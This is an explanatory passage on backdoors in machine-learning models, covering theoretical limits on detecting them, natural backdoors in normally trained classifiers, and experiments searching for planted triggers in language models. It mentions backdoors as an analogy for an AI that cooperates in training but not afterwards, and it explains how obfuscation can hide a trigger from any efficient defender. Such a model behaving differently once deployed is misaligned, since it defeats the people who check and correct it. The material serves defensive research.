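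To win, the defender uses the suspect function to label about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs. A sample of this size has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input whose answer the attacker changed. The defender predicts the answer on the suspect input from this sample, repeats this with new samples, and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the function's answer. In the proof, the probability of failure is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this bound is 0.15%, but with $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, it exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee.

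When $\varepsilon$ is about $1/d$, the attacker can take $d$ inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers and flip the answer on one of them. The backdoored function is then as typical of the class as the original. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, so for a large network this guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

The general strategy also takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use it to make the predictions and so defend the class efficiently. The reverse is not always true, since Christiano and colleagues give an artificial class that a defender can protect efficiently but no efficient algorithm can learn.

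Small decision trees are a more natural example of defence taking less computation than learning. Assume that all inputs are equally likely and consist of yes-or-no values. A leaf at depth $k$ receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf at depth 20 or more. Suppose the backdoor changes the output on at most a fraction $2^{-40}$ of inputs. The trigger must then reach a leaf at depth 20 or more in either the original tree or the backdoored one. Because the trigger is random, it is unlikely to reach a leaf that deep in the original tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that does so in the tree being checked, which takes only as long as running the tree once.

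Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the model reaches its answer. They hope to find similar defences for other kinds of model, partly because they see backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training but not afterwards. Defences that rely on learning are less convincing against such a system, since the learning process itself could have produced the unwanted behaviour.

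"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that efficient defence is impossible for general programs if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An attacker can scramble a program so that its answer on the trigger looks random to anyone without a secret key. No efficient defender can then tell noticeably better than chance whether the attacker has flipped that answer. The paper describes ordinary training as unlikely to produce this construction, although training could produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense.

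### Backdoors that nobody planted

These theorems assume that a clean function exists and an attacker has changed it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found that normally trained models have similar weaknesses. They define a natural backdoor as a fixed change to the input that makes such a model misclassify many inputs, although a person would still classify them correctly.

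One study found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.8% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to a single class. In a sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the predicted sentiment of 90% of test reviews.

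Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. They report that defences designed for planted backdoors are largely ineffective against natural ones. Pruning probably has little to remove, because a natural backdoor may come from the same features that the network uses for its ordinary task. Tao and colleagues were able to remove the backdoors they studied through further targeted training, with less than a 2% loss of accuracy.

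These models are several years old, so the counts may not apply to current ones. But even a perfect repair of a planted backdoor could leave natural backdoors that an attacker could use. Finding a working trigger with a scanner also doesn't prove that someone planted it.

### Whether a defender must know the attacker's aim

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defending a language model against a well-made backdoor is impossible without knowing the attacker's aim. One of their reasons is that language models contain many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. A defender who searched for all such behaviours would get many false alarms.

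Their other reason is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present. This is true of the model's outputs, but its weights or activations may still contain traces. In vision transformers, for example, a test that used only the weights found some kinds of backdoor. The 2022 theorems show that a backdoor can be undetectable even from the weights, but they cover only particular kinds of network.

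Knowing what a backdoor does is also not enough to find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six language models with 1 to 70 billion weights, then searched for the triggers as a defender who knew what the backdoor did. The strength of the refusal directions barely differed between clean and backdoored models. A gradient-based search for prompts that suppress refusal found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Another method, which also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

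Microsoft's 2026 scanner doesn't need to know the attacker's exact aim, but it assumes the aim's general form. It therefore doesn't contradict the post's claim about arbitrary backdoors, where the defender can't make that assumption. Microsoft says the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's output, but this applies to the search for candidate triggers, which relies on the model leaking memorised training examples. The final check looks for a particular kind of behaviour, such as giving nearly the same answer to unrelated questions. "Respond Spanish:" would probably not be flagged, since the Spanish answers would still differ in content.

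The 2024 removal theorems are a clearer exception to the post's claim because they apply whatever the attacker wants. They instead require the defender to know something about the correct answers, such as that they are linear. Nobody can describe a general-purpose chat model's correct answers that precisely, so its defenders still have to specify which behaviours they want to remove.
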